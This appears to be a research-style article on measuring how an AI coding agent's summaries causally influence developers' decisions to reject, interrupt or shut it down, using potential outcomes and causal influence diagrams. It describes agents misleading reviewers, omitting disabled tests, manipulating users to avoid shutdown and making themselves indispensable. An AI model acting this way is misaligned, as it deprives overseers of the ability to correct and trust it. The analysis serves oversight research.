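# Measuring an AI System's Causal Influence on Whether Humans Decide to Correct It

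## What is being measured, and why counting interventions does not measure it

People who operate an AI system can normally correct it by discarding a piece of its work, interrupting it, retraining it or switching it off. Whether they do so depends on what they know about the system, and much of that comes from the system's own outputs, explanations and progress reports. The system can therefore change how often people correct it. Its influence on correction is the difference between the probability that people correct it after seeing its outputs and the probability that they would have corrected it after seeing something else instead.

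Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, an AI system that takes a programming task in ordinary language, edits the files, and runs commands and tests. The agent usually returns its work as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that takes effect only when someone accepts, or "merges", it. The company's developers review each pull request along with the agent's summary of what it changed and why. They can merge the request, reject it, or stop the agent halfway through. These developers are overseers, meaning people with both the authority and the means to correct the system. The question is how much the agent's summary changes what they do.

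### Kinds of correction and who decides on them

Even a single developer at this company makes two kinds of decision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, separates reviewing the code an agent produces from approving the actions it takes along the way, such as running a command or installing a package. The effects of an action may never appear in the finished code, so someone who reads the code carefully can still miss them.

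Other corrections are outside the reviewer's control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people override or halt single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers watch performance over many tasks and recalibrate or retrain. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. The paper's list of interventions includes flagging a case and escalating it, but these only pass the case to someone who can make a correction. For the coding agent, the actual corrections are roughly as follows.

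| Correction | What it means here | Who typically decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an output | Closing a pull request unmerged, or refusing a command | The reviewing developer |
| Interrupting | Stopping the agent in the middle of a task | The developer watching it |
| Rolling back | Returning to an earlier version of the agent | The team that runs the agent |
| Retraining | Changing the underlying model's behaviour | The model's developer, sometimes under a compliance order |
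| Shutting down | Withdrawing the agent from use | Management or a compliance officer |

A reviewer reads one summary, while a manager reads months of statistics. An agent could therefore heavily influence the reviewer's decision to correct it and hardly affect the manager's, so any estimate of influence has to be tied to a specific correction.

What happens when nobody acts also matters. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate from a switch. A pull request has a gate, because it isn't merged until a person approves it. An agent that runs its commands under automatic approval while a developer watches has only a switch, because it continues unless somebody intervenes. A gate leaves a record of every decision, but a switch leaves one only when somebody uses it, so a developer who watched closely and found nothing wrong produces the same log as one who wasn't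 watching. Baum and Laux point out that the attentive developer still contributed something, because they would have vetoed a defective output.

### Why a count of interventions misleads

A count of interventions cannot by itself show why people intervene more or less often, although counting is the obvious way to measure an AI system's influence on them. Companies do keep such counts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for example, reports that interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while its coding agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent's improvement may well explain the drop, but confirming that would take evidence beyond the count.

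Some invented numbers show why. The company's agent submits 200 pull requests a month. Fifty have flaws, and reviewers reject 40 of those and none of the others. Six months later, they reject only 20. The last column of the table gives the number the same reviewers would have rejected if they had read a neutral report, which describes the same changes but was not written by the agent.

| What changed in the half-year | Flawed requests | Rejections | Flawed requests merged | Rejections with a neutral report |
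|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes fewer mistakes | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Reviewers, under a heavier workload, read less closely | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| The agent's summaries talk reviewers out of rejecting | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The count of rejections is 20 in every row. Only the last column shows that the summaries had an effect in one of these histories and not in the others, and no log contains that column because it describes something that did not happen. Counting the flawed requests that were approved would help distinguish better code from worse oversight, but it would not distinguish inattention from persuasion.

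Inattention may explain a lack of interventions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, and many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. Asking reviewers for more decisions does not necessarily help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers five hundred, and argues against assuming that the second is safer, because each referral uses up attention and pushes the reviewer towards rubber-stamping. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in field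 data that reviewers approved more and commented less with experience, but the data did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved, so the change could reflect either inattention or better code.

The table simplifies one case. If months of the agent's polished summaries have made reviewers read less closely, then its outputs have influenced them after all. Replacing one summary with a neutral report would not reveal this influence, because those reviewers would skim the neutral report too. Detecting it would require a comparison with reviewers who had not spent months reading the agent's summaries.

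Counts also include events that are not corrections. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi et al., 2026) inspected 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% showed no visible reason. Merge counts can also mislead, because many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, according to work surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), and a merge that nobody reviewed is hardly an overseer's decision to let the agent proceed.

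### Two outcomes for one decision

Statisticians have a standard notation for the missing column. Take one decision: a particular reviewer facing a particular pull request. Let Y(1) be 1 if the reviewer would correct the agent after seeing its outputs, and 0 if not. Let Y(0) be 1 if the same reviewer would correct it after seeing the comparator, which is whatever takes the place of the agent's outputs (here, the neutral report), and 0 if not. These are the two potential outcomes of the decision, and the influence on it is Y(1) − Y(0). The difference has three possible values:

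- −1: the summary prevents a correction that would otherwise have happened.
- 0: the summary makes no difference to the decision.
- +1: the summary prompts a correction that would not otherwise have happened.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses the same notation for judges' decisions on pretrial detention. D(1) is the decision a judge would make after seeing an algorithm's risk assessment, and D(0) is the decision the judge would make without seeing it.

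Holland (1986) argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The influence of the agent's summary is therefore defined only in comparison with an alternative, such as a neutral report or no summary, and these two comparisons may give quite different numbers.

Holland also named the obstacle to observing an individual effect. The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference is that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit. Once a reviewer has read the agent's summary, for example, nobody can observe what that reviewer would have decided without reading it. One way around this is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials, as people do when they flick a light switch up and down and conclude that it controls the lamp. The assumption is reasonable for lamps, but a reviewer who sees the same pull request a second time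 remembers the first, and that memory affects the second decision.

Holland's other way round is to give up on the single decision and estimate an average over many. Some decisions supply information about Y(1), others about Y(0), and the difference between the two averages is the average effect:

influence on correction = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over all the decisions in question. In the history where the summaries lead reviewers not to reject requests, reviewers correct 20 of 200 requests after reading the summaries and would have corrected 40 after reading a neutral report. The influence is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, a fall of ten percentage points in the correction rate.

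We could equally say that the summaries halved the rate of correction. The choice of scale matters most for rare events. If an agent's reports cut the chance of a shutdown from two in a thousand to one, the chance falls by only 0.1 percentage points, but half of the shutdowns no longer happen.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In an example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), a treatment helps six of 20 imaginary patients and harms six others, so its average effect is zero. A coding agent could produce the same pattern by alerting reviewers to its trivial mistakes and steering them past its serious ones. It therefore helps to estimate influence separately for warranted corrections, meaning those required by a standard fixed in advance.

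The notation assumes that what one reviewer reads does not change another's decision. *Causal Inference* calls violations of this assumption interference, and they are easy to imagine among developers who share an office and a chat channel. A reviewer who learns from a neutral report that the agent has been disabling tests will tell the others, and their decisions will then no longer show what effect the agent's summaries alone would have had.

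### Confounding, and what randomisation does about it

Estimates of the average effect from existing records can be confounded. Pull requests whose reviewers relied on the agent's summary may differ from those whose reviewers relied on something else in other ways that also affect correction.

Suppose the company has 1,000 pull requests, half routine and half risky. Reviewers reject 10% of the routine ones and 50% of the risky ones, whatever they have read, so the agent's summary has no influence on their decisions. But the reviewers choose what to read. They read only the summary for 400 of the routine requests and 100 of the risky ones, and commission a neutral report for the rest. They therefore reject 40 + 50 = 90 of the 500 requests where they read the summary, or 18%, and 10 + 200 = 210 of the 500 where they read the neutral report, or 42%. Comparing these rates makes the summaries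 appear to reduce correction by 24 percentage points, even though they have no effect.

Real records contain confounders of this size. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, acceptance was 33% in repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. If agents write fuller summaries in the repositories that accept more of their work, a naive comparison will overstate how much the summaries increase acceptance.

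Statistical adjustment can account only for variables that were measured. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers accepted 28.3% of pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched the code, against 80.0% of those with little mismatch. The association held after controlling for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. Reviewers may well reject pull requests because the descriptions are misleading, but an agent that has misunderstood its task is likely to write both a wrong description and unwanted code, so the code alone could explain the rejections. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that well-structured descriptions were associated with faster reviews, but acknowledges that the changes themselves may have been simpler or better.

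Randomisation removes this problem. The company flips a coin for each pull request and shows the reviewer the agent's summary on heads and the neutral report on tails. The flip doesn't depend on risk, so each group receives about 250 routine and 250 risky requests, and reviewers reject about 25 + 125 = 150 in each. The rejection rate is about 30% in both groups and the estimated influence is about zero, as it should be. Randomisation also balances, on average, confounders that nobody has thought of, such as a reviewer's mood or a looming deadline. Chance imbalances remain, but they shrink as the number of decisions grows, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be.

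An experiment measures the effect of whatever it randomises. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) also randomises within the work of AI agents, but it randomises whether an intervention occurs, so it measures the effect of interventions on agents. Influence on correction runs in the opposite direction, from the agent to the person who might intervene.

### Why the quantity matters

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is the standard statement of the concern behind this measurement. It calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with outside correction, and sets four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report that they are broken. And it must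 preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself. The paper argues that most goals give a capable system a reason to fail these requirements, because a system usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps running with that goal unchanged.

Forbidding an AI system to resist correction would achieve little without also forbidding it to manipulate the people who decide whether to correct it. A coding agent that halts the instant a developer presses stop passes any test of obedience, but it could also pass by making sure that no developer ever wants to press stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore ask that the system follow the human's instructions and not inappropriately influence the decision to give them. Engineers can test obedience by pressing the button, but they need a comparator to detect influence on the decision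 to press it.

The word "inappropriately" matters because influence is not bad in itself. If the agent writes in its summary that it could not get a test to pass and switched the test off, more reviewers will rightly reject the request. An honest report can also lower the rate of correction. Soares and colleagues mention a system that takes extra care to make its subsystems correctable, which reassures its programmers and makes a shutdown less likely without any manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that people who know more about what a system will do can stay safe with fewer shutdown requests. A summary would have no influence only if reviewers ignored it or if it contained no information beyond the neutral report.

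So neither the size nor the sign of the influence shows whether the agent has informed its overseers or manipulated them. Judging that requires, among other things, knowing which corrections were warranted, and ordinary records are poor evidence of this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls this the selective labels problem, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone observes. When a reviewer rejects a pull request, the code never runs, so the company does not find out whether it would have failed.

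## Drawing the causal diagram of a correction decision

An experiment can show that the coding agent's summaries halve the rejection rate without showing how. The summaries may have given reviewers accurate information about the code, flattered them, or given them less reason to look closely. Drawing these routes in a causal diagram before collecting data helps experimenters see which variables to record. The diagram also shows where the agent's reward gives it an incentive to influence its reviewers.

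### Nodes, arrows and functions

The usual tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what, in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and others for its goals. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out the version that most later work uses. Analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if it has learned to optimise some objective. The arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and there are three kinds of node:

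- A decision node is a choice that the agent makes, such as what code and summary to submit.
- A chance node, which Everitt and colleagues call a structure node, is any other feature of the situation, such as how hard the task is or whether the tests pass.
- A utility node is something the agent's objective tells it to make as large as possible. No arrows leave it.

An arrow from a variable into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent can observe that variable when it decides. If the company hides some tests from the agent, no arrow runs from those tests to the agent's decision.

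The graph records only which variables affect which. A structural causal influence model also gives every chance and utility node a function that computes the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own random term. Decision nodes have no function until the agent supplies a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. With a policy in place, we can calculate what would happen if somebody forced a variable to take a particular value. The notation do(X = x) means replacing X's function with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. The two potential outcomes of a review are the values of the correction node when somebody makes the reviewer read the agent's summary, Y(1), or the neutral report, Y(0).

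### Five routes to the reviewer's decision

For the coding agent, the smallest useful diagram is:

outputs → correction → reward

"Outputs" is the decision node and covers both the code and the summary. "Correction" is whether the reviewer rejects the pull request. "Reward" is the utility node. Suppose the company trains the agent on its merge record, with a reward of 1 for a merge and 0 for a rejection. The last node is a chance node for the task, with an information link into "Outputs".

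Correction is a chance node here, even though the reviewer makes a decision. Carey and Everitt also draw the human's request this way, because they are analysing the agent's choice and treat the person as part of its environment. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes the alternative, a multi-agent influence diagram, which gives each party decision nodes and suits a reviewer who adapts to the agent. Carey (2024) warns in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that if another party observes an agent's policy and responds strategically, influence can travel along pathways missing from the original graph. For example, a reviewer who has learned that the agent always reports passing tests will discount that report. The discount depends on the agent's general habits as well as on the summary the reviewer is reading.

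The arrow from outputs to correction still leaves out most of what an overseer would want to know. Replacing it with intermediate nodes gives five routes from outputs to correction.

| Route | What the outputs change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | Whether the code has a flaw | The agent fixes the bug, so there is nothing to reject |
| Beliefs | What the reviewer thinks the code does | The summary reports passing tests but omits that one is switched off |
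| Feelings or values | How the reviewer feels about rejecting, or what they care about | The summary argues that speed matters more than thorough testing |
| Attention | How closely the reviewer looks | A long run of good requests makes checking seem pointless |
| Cost of stopping | What the company loses by correcting | The agent has half-converted a database, which is unusable until it finishes |

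Some of these routes meet at the reviewer's beliefs. Reviewers cannot see quality directly, so they infer it from test results and their own reading of the code. The summary shapes the same beliefs by a path that does not pass through quality. A reviewer may therefore be confident because the code is good or because the summary is persuasive, and asking how confident they are will not distinguish the two. The diagram also needs an arrow from attention to beliefs, because a reviewer who only skims the code relies mostly on the summary. If the agent runs until somebody interrupts it, the diagram needs another arrow from attention directly to correction, because a person has to be watching the agent to interrupt it.

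*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the power to halt AI agents, describes two weaknesses of human overseers that this diagram can represent. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, affects the decision through the overseer's beliefs. Vigilance also decays when people monitor a process that rarely needs them to act, which affects the decision through attention.

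The only arrow into this agent's reward comes from correction. It is easy to add another from the reviewer's beliefs, but those beliefs bring the agent no reward unless they lead to a merge. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026), which gives a procedure for constructing influence diagrams, attaches value nodes only to variables that contribute value themselves. Variables that matter only as means, like the reviewer's beliefs, are accounted for by the causal arrows.

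Information links need similar care because the agent may know about a shortcut in its code that reviewers can learn of only from its summary. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead an agent to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the related problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

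### When the agent gains by influencing its reviewers

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive to capture the idea that an agent can do better at its goal by influencing a variable X. Suppose an agent can write either a plain or a glossy summary of the same piece of code. Reviewers reject 20% of requests with plain summaries and 10% of those with glossy ones. The expected reward is 0.8 for plain and 0.9 for glossy, so the best policy is to write glossy summaries.

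Now imagine that the agent writes the glossy summary but reviewers form the beliefs that the plain one would have given them. If summaries work only through beliefs, the expected reward falls to 0.8. The change shows that the agent was gaining reward by way of the reviewers' beliefs, so it has an instrumental control incentive on them. In general, there is such an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

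E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the agent's total utility, o is what it observes, and X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen decision d. U_{X_d} is the utility when X is set to X_d but the agent's actual decision still affects everything else.

Checking this inequality requires all the functions in the model, which a company will rarely have. Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph alone answers a slightly weaker question. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

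decision → … → X → … → utility

"Admits" means that at least one model with this graph contains the incentive. If there is no path from the decision to X, the agent cannot change X, and if there is no path from X to utility, changing X does not affect its utility. In either case the two expectations are equal. For the converse, Everitt and colleagues take any graph with a path from the decision through X to utility and build a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is zero. The agent's decision then affects its utility only through X, so the incentive exists. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

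The merge-trained agent fails this test on every route, because quality, beliefs, feelings, attention, the cost of stopping and correction itself all lie on paths from its outputs to its reward. The incentive to write good code, which the company wants, has the same form in the graph as the incentive to mislead. The agent has no incentive to influence a variable only if it cannot affect that variable, such as the difficulty of the task, or if the variable never affects its reward.

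### Cutting the path, and what that leaves unsolved

The company could instead reward the agent for passing hidden tests, whatever the reviewers decide. The path from outputs through quality to reward remains, but beliefs no longer lead to reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar fix for a system that recommends posts, which has an incentive to change users' opinions if it is rewarded for their clicks. They would instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. This model has to predict clicks based on users' original opinions, not on opinions that earlier posts have changed.

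The repair can fail if the diagram leaves out an arrow. For example, if a reviewer interrupts the agent halfway through a task, the unfinished code will fail the hidden tests. Correction then affects quality, which affects reward, so the agent again gains by discouraging interruptions. The same happens if a rejection leads to retraining and the agent's objective includes its reward on later tasks.

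*MONA* (2025) deals with incentives that work through later steps. Its training method optimises each action only for its immediate results and uses an overseer's approval to account for the longer term. The paper proves that such an agent has a control incentive on the current step's state and rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all of them. The approval is itself one of the current rewards, so the agent can still gain by influencing what the overseer believes at that step.

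Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, instead compensates the agent for being stopped. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it continues and 0 if somebody shuts it down. It can gain up to 10 by preventing a shutdown request. If the designers add 10 to its utility when a request occurs, the agent expects the same utility either way and gains nothing by changing the probability of a request. Carey and Everitt explain that the agent in effect plans as if the request will not come. The diagram it optimises for has no arrow from its earlier actions to the request. Utility indifference is thus a special case of excluding selected paths from an agent's objective.

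An agent that plans as if nobody will stop it has no reason to keep its stop button working, and it may delegate tasks to other agents that ignore the button. Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) addresses this by having the agent prepare both for being asked to stop and for not being asked, while ignoring its own influence on which happens. But neither way of planning gives the agent a reason to keep its overseer informed.

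Neither method prevents side effects either. In a counterexample by Carey and Everitt, a human operator wants the agent to shut down half the time, and manipulation can stop the operator from asking. Manipulation also happens to raise the agent's reward if it continues running, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator, even though they gain nothing by preventing the request. The operator's expected utility is then −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

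Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, state that removing an agent's incentive to change a variable is enough only if the variable is "stable", meaning that an agent which isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives use as a mallet. Reviewers' attention does not seem stable in this sense. If vigilance decays whenever a process rarely needs intervention, an agent could erode it just by being right most of the time.

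### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt's shutdown problem asks what would guarantee that an overseer is no worse off for having used a system. It can contain many variables, but it must include this chain:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is everything the system does before the human decides whether to stop it, including what it tells them. H is the human's request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down". D₂ is the system's response. S is whether the system and any agents it has created actually shut down, with S = 0 meaning they have. U is the benefit to the human, not the system's reward, and U = 0 is neutral. Carey and Everitt set three conditions.

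- **Obedience**, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system always shuts down when a request is made, even in situations where the human would not in fact have made one.
- **Vigilance**, if E[U | o_H] < E[U_{S=0} | o_H], then H = 0. Here o_H is what the human can observe and U_{S=0} is the benefit if the system shuts down. The human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, continuing is expected to be worse.
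- **Caution**, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level.

A vigilant human may ask for more shutdowns than necessary and can miss some flaws. If a reviewer cannot observe any difference between a flawed pull request and a good one, and merging is better on average, a vigilant reviewer will merge both. A standard based on information discovered later would count merging the flawed one as a missed correction.

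Carey and Everitt illustrate the problem with a chatbot whose training rewards long conversations. Let L be 1 if the conversation is good for the user and 0 if it is bad, with equal probability. Let M be 1 if the chatbot manipulates the user and 0 if not. Carey gives the remaining equations:

H = M ⊕ L, S = O, U = S(2L − 1)

The symbol ⊕ means that H equals L if the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user and the opposite of L if it does. O is the chatbot's response, 1 to continue and 0 to stop. Continuing is worth +1 to the user if the conversation is good and −1 if it is bad, and stopping is worth 0. Carey and Everitt discuss the policies they call respect-obey and manipulate-invert. The equations also give the result for a chatbot that manipulates the user and then obeys.

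| Policy | If the conversation is bad | If the conversation is good | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey (M = 0, O = H) | User asks to stop, chatbot stops: 0 | User does not ask, chatbot continues: +1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate-invert (M = 1, O = 1 − H) | User does not ask, chatbot stops anyway: 0 | User asks to stop, chatbot continues: +1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate-obey (M = 1, O = H) | User does not ask, chatbot continues: −1 | User asks to stop, chatbot stops: 0 | −1/2 |

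Respect-obey meets all three conditions. Manipulate-invert benefits the user just as much but disobeys every request, so the user relies entirely on the chatbot's judgement of what is good for them. Manipulate-obey is obedient and cautious but still does harm, because the user doesn't ask when they should.

A test of obedience would not detect this failure. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of AI agents at work and checked whether the agents stopped. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on a set of coding tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Some carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. The experimenters supply the request themselves, which amounts to do(H = 0), so the tests measure only obedience.

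Together, the three conditions guarantee that the expected benefit is not negative. The proof sorts situations by what the human observes. Where continuing is expected to be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the human gets the shutdown outcome. Everywhere else, letting the system run as it does is expected to be at least as good as shutting it down. Averaging over all situations gives

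E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Vigilance and obedience give the left-hand inequality, and caution gives the right-hand one.

Without caution, a system could avoid correction by making itself indispensable. Suppose the coding agent has moved the company's billing onto software that only the agent can operate. Compared with never having used the agent, the company loses 4 if the agent keeps running and 10 if it stops. A vigilant manager leaves the agent running because stopping it would lose more. The agent would have obeyed a request to stop, but the manager doesn't make one, and the company is still worse off. Caution rules this out, because the expected benefit after a shutdown is −10.

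In the billing example, the manager knows all the facts and would make the same decision after reading a neutral report, so the agent's summaries have no influence. The agent's earlier work prevented the correction, and a comparison would reveal that effect only if it replaced the earlier work as well as the summaries.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the three conditions to a game in which the system also sends the human messages. It proves that neither obedience-like properties nor net benefit implies the other. The paper's design ranks deference first, then keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. Truthfulness here requires only that every sentence the system utters be true, so a system can satisfy it by saying nothing or by sending true but selective messages. The design's guarantee of net benefit still assumes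 a vigilant human, and experiments are needed to test whether real overseers stay vigilant after reading a system's messages.

Researchers also disagree about whether systems should avoid prompting corrections. One formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley requires that an agent not try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

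### Incentive, intention and effect

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram would be the same whether an agent gained a great deal from misleading reviewers or almost nothing.

The definition concerns optimal policies, so real agents may also fail to act on an incentive. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls causal influence diagrams descriptive and proposes measuring whether an incentive changes behaviour. It argues that an incentive that never enters an agent's decision problem does not affect what the agent does, however anyone describes it.

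Intention, by contrast, concerns why an agent chose one policy over another. Carey builds on a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which the test for intending an effect on X is whether a worse policy would have done as well if it had come with the same effect. If reviewers of the merge-trained agent's plain summary somehow had the beliefs that its glossy summary produces, the plain summary would also earn 0.9. The glossy summary's whole advantage was therefore its effect on beliefs, and an agent that understood this and chose the glossy summary intended that effect. The test uses the agent's own model of the world, so an agent that wrongly expects flattery to work can intend an influence that never occurs.

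Now suppose that the company rewards the agent only for the style of its summaries, and glossy ones score higher. The reviewers' beliefs do not affect the reward, so the agent has no incentive to change them and, on this definition, no intention to. The rejection rate still falls from 20% to 10%. Carey's graphical criterion for what he calls an impact incentive covers such side effects. It requires only that the agent's decision lead to both the variable and utility; neither has to lie on the path to the other. His example is a recommender whose most clickable videos happen to be persuasive, so it changes viewers' preferences without gaining anything from the change. Such changes can accumulate over time.

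*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's propensity to use manipulative tactics separately from its efficacy, meaning how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, UK and India. The same distinction applies to a coding agent, which could use manipulative phrases that reviewers ignore, or strongly influence them with a summary that contains none.

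Conclusions about incentives also depend on how the analyst draws the agent. Carey describes a learning system that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent, the diagram contains an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the environment. If the agent is only the component that picks the action, the same influence on the next state is a side effect. The machine and its effect on the environment are the same in both diagrams, so the choice between them does not change the influence on correction that an experiment measures. Carey notes that researchers with abundant experimental data might not need the graphical criteria, because they could compute safety properties directly.

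## Choosing the comparison and the outcome

Before running an experiment, the company has to decide what reviewers will see in place of the agent's summary and which of their reactions to record. Suppose reviewers reject 15% of pull requests after reading the agent's summary. The table gives invented rejection rates for the same code when reviewers see something else.

| What reviewers get instead | Rejection rate | Influence of the agent's summary |
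|---|---|---|
| Only the code | 22% | −7 points |
| The code and a raw log of the agent's actions | 12% | +3 points |
| The code and a neutral report | 20% | −5 points |
| The code and a summary by the agent's previous version | 17% | −2 points |
| The code and one of the agent's ten draft summaries, picked at random | 15% | 0 |

All five estimates are correct. The agent's summary lowers the rejection rate, raises it or leaves it alone, depending on the comparator.

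### What each comparator measures

Showing reviewers only the code is the easiest option, and it suits a company that is deciding whether to have summaries at all. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, which used this kind of design, a judge in Wisconsin received an algorithm's risk scores only in even-numbered cases. But this design can't separate the effect of useful information from the effect of persuasion. A reviewer without a summary may reject a large change because it would take hours to understand. Adding a group with a neutral report separates the two effects. In the table, the neutral report lowers rejections by 2 points compared with no report, and the agent's own summary lowers them by another 5.

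A raw log has the advantage that the agent doesn't write it; the software around the agent records each action as it happens. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such logs with agents' closing reports in thousands of real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report contained four claims, and the average report referred to about one action in eleven. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests passed, but the log showed only searches through the test files.

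But people find records of an agent's steps hard to use. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology firm to supervise a web-browsing agent. The participants found its step-by-step trace verbose, and 10 of 12 completed attempts at one task, calculating the savings from annual aquarium passes, ended in a wrong answer. The trace also contained the agent's own descriptions, and in one case the agent listed three items as added to a shopping cart when it had added only two. The participant believed it. So the +3 in the table might only mean that reviewers gave up on the log and approved the code.

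A neutral report takes about as much effort to read as the agent's summary, so comparing the two isolates the effect of what the agent chose to say and how it said it. Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult. If the report only restates the agent's claims in flat language, the comparison measures the effect of tone but not of omissions. If the agent left out that it had disabled a test, the neutral report has to mention that the test was disabled for the comparison to measure the effect of leaving it out.

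Who writes the neutral report also matters. Engineers are slow and expensive, while another AI model may be biased. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the logs supported 99 of the agents' claims, it accepted 67%, while a human coder accepted 36%. A report by such a lenient model would probably also overstate how well the agent did, which would make the agent's influence look smaller than it is.

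Some studies deliberately use a comparator that isn't neutral. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, while the other participants chatted with a model that argued for one side. The difference between the groups shows how much more the model influenced people than one-sided cards did, but not how far either group ended up from where balanced information would have left them.

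Comparing the agent with its previous version suits a decision about releasing an update. The old version should describe the new version's code, because otherwise the estimate will also include any change in the quality of the code. This comparison can miss small changes that add up. If five successive versions each lower the rejection rate by 2 percentage points, every release looks harmless, but the total drop is 10 points.

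A random policy, which here means picking one of the agent's drafts at random, doesn't require anyone to define neutrality. Research on recommender systems uses random policies to approximate natural shifts, the changes people would have undergone without steering. For the coding agent, this comparison tests whether the summary the agent chose affects reviewers differently from the others it could have written. If all ten drafts make the code look equally good, the estimate is zero, however misleading they are. If some drafts are nonsense, reviewers may reject the code for that reason alone.

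For most questions about oversight, the best main comparator is a neutral report that includes the material facts the agent left out. A code-only group should be added where the company can afford it. All groups should be told the same things about the agent's track record. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it is not easy to help people judge a system they know is usually but not always right.

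### Four outcomes

The simplest outcome is whether a correction happens. It needs a deadline and a rule for separately recording rejections unrelated to the code, such as rejections of duplicates.

How long a correction takes matters most when the agent acts while people watch. Some runs (tasks the agent carries out from start to finish) are never corrected, so averaging only the corrected ones can mislead. Suppose developers watch ten runs of an hour each. With neutral progress reports, they stop six, after 20 minutes on average. With the agent's own reports, they stop only the three most blatant failures, after 10 minutes on average. If we average only the stopped runs, the agent's reports appear to halve the reaction time. But if we count each run that nobody stopped as 60 minutes, the average rises from 36 minutes with neutral reports to 45 with the agent's.

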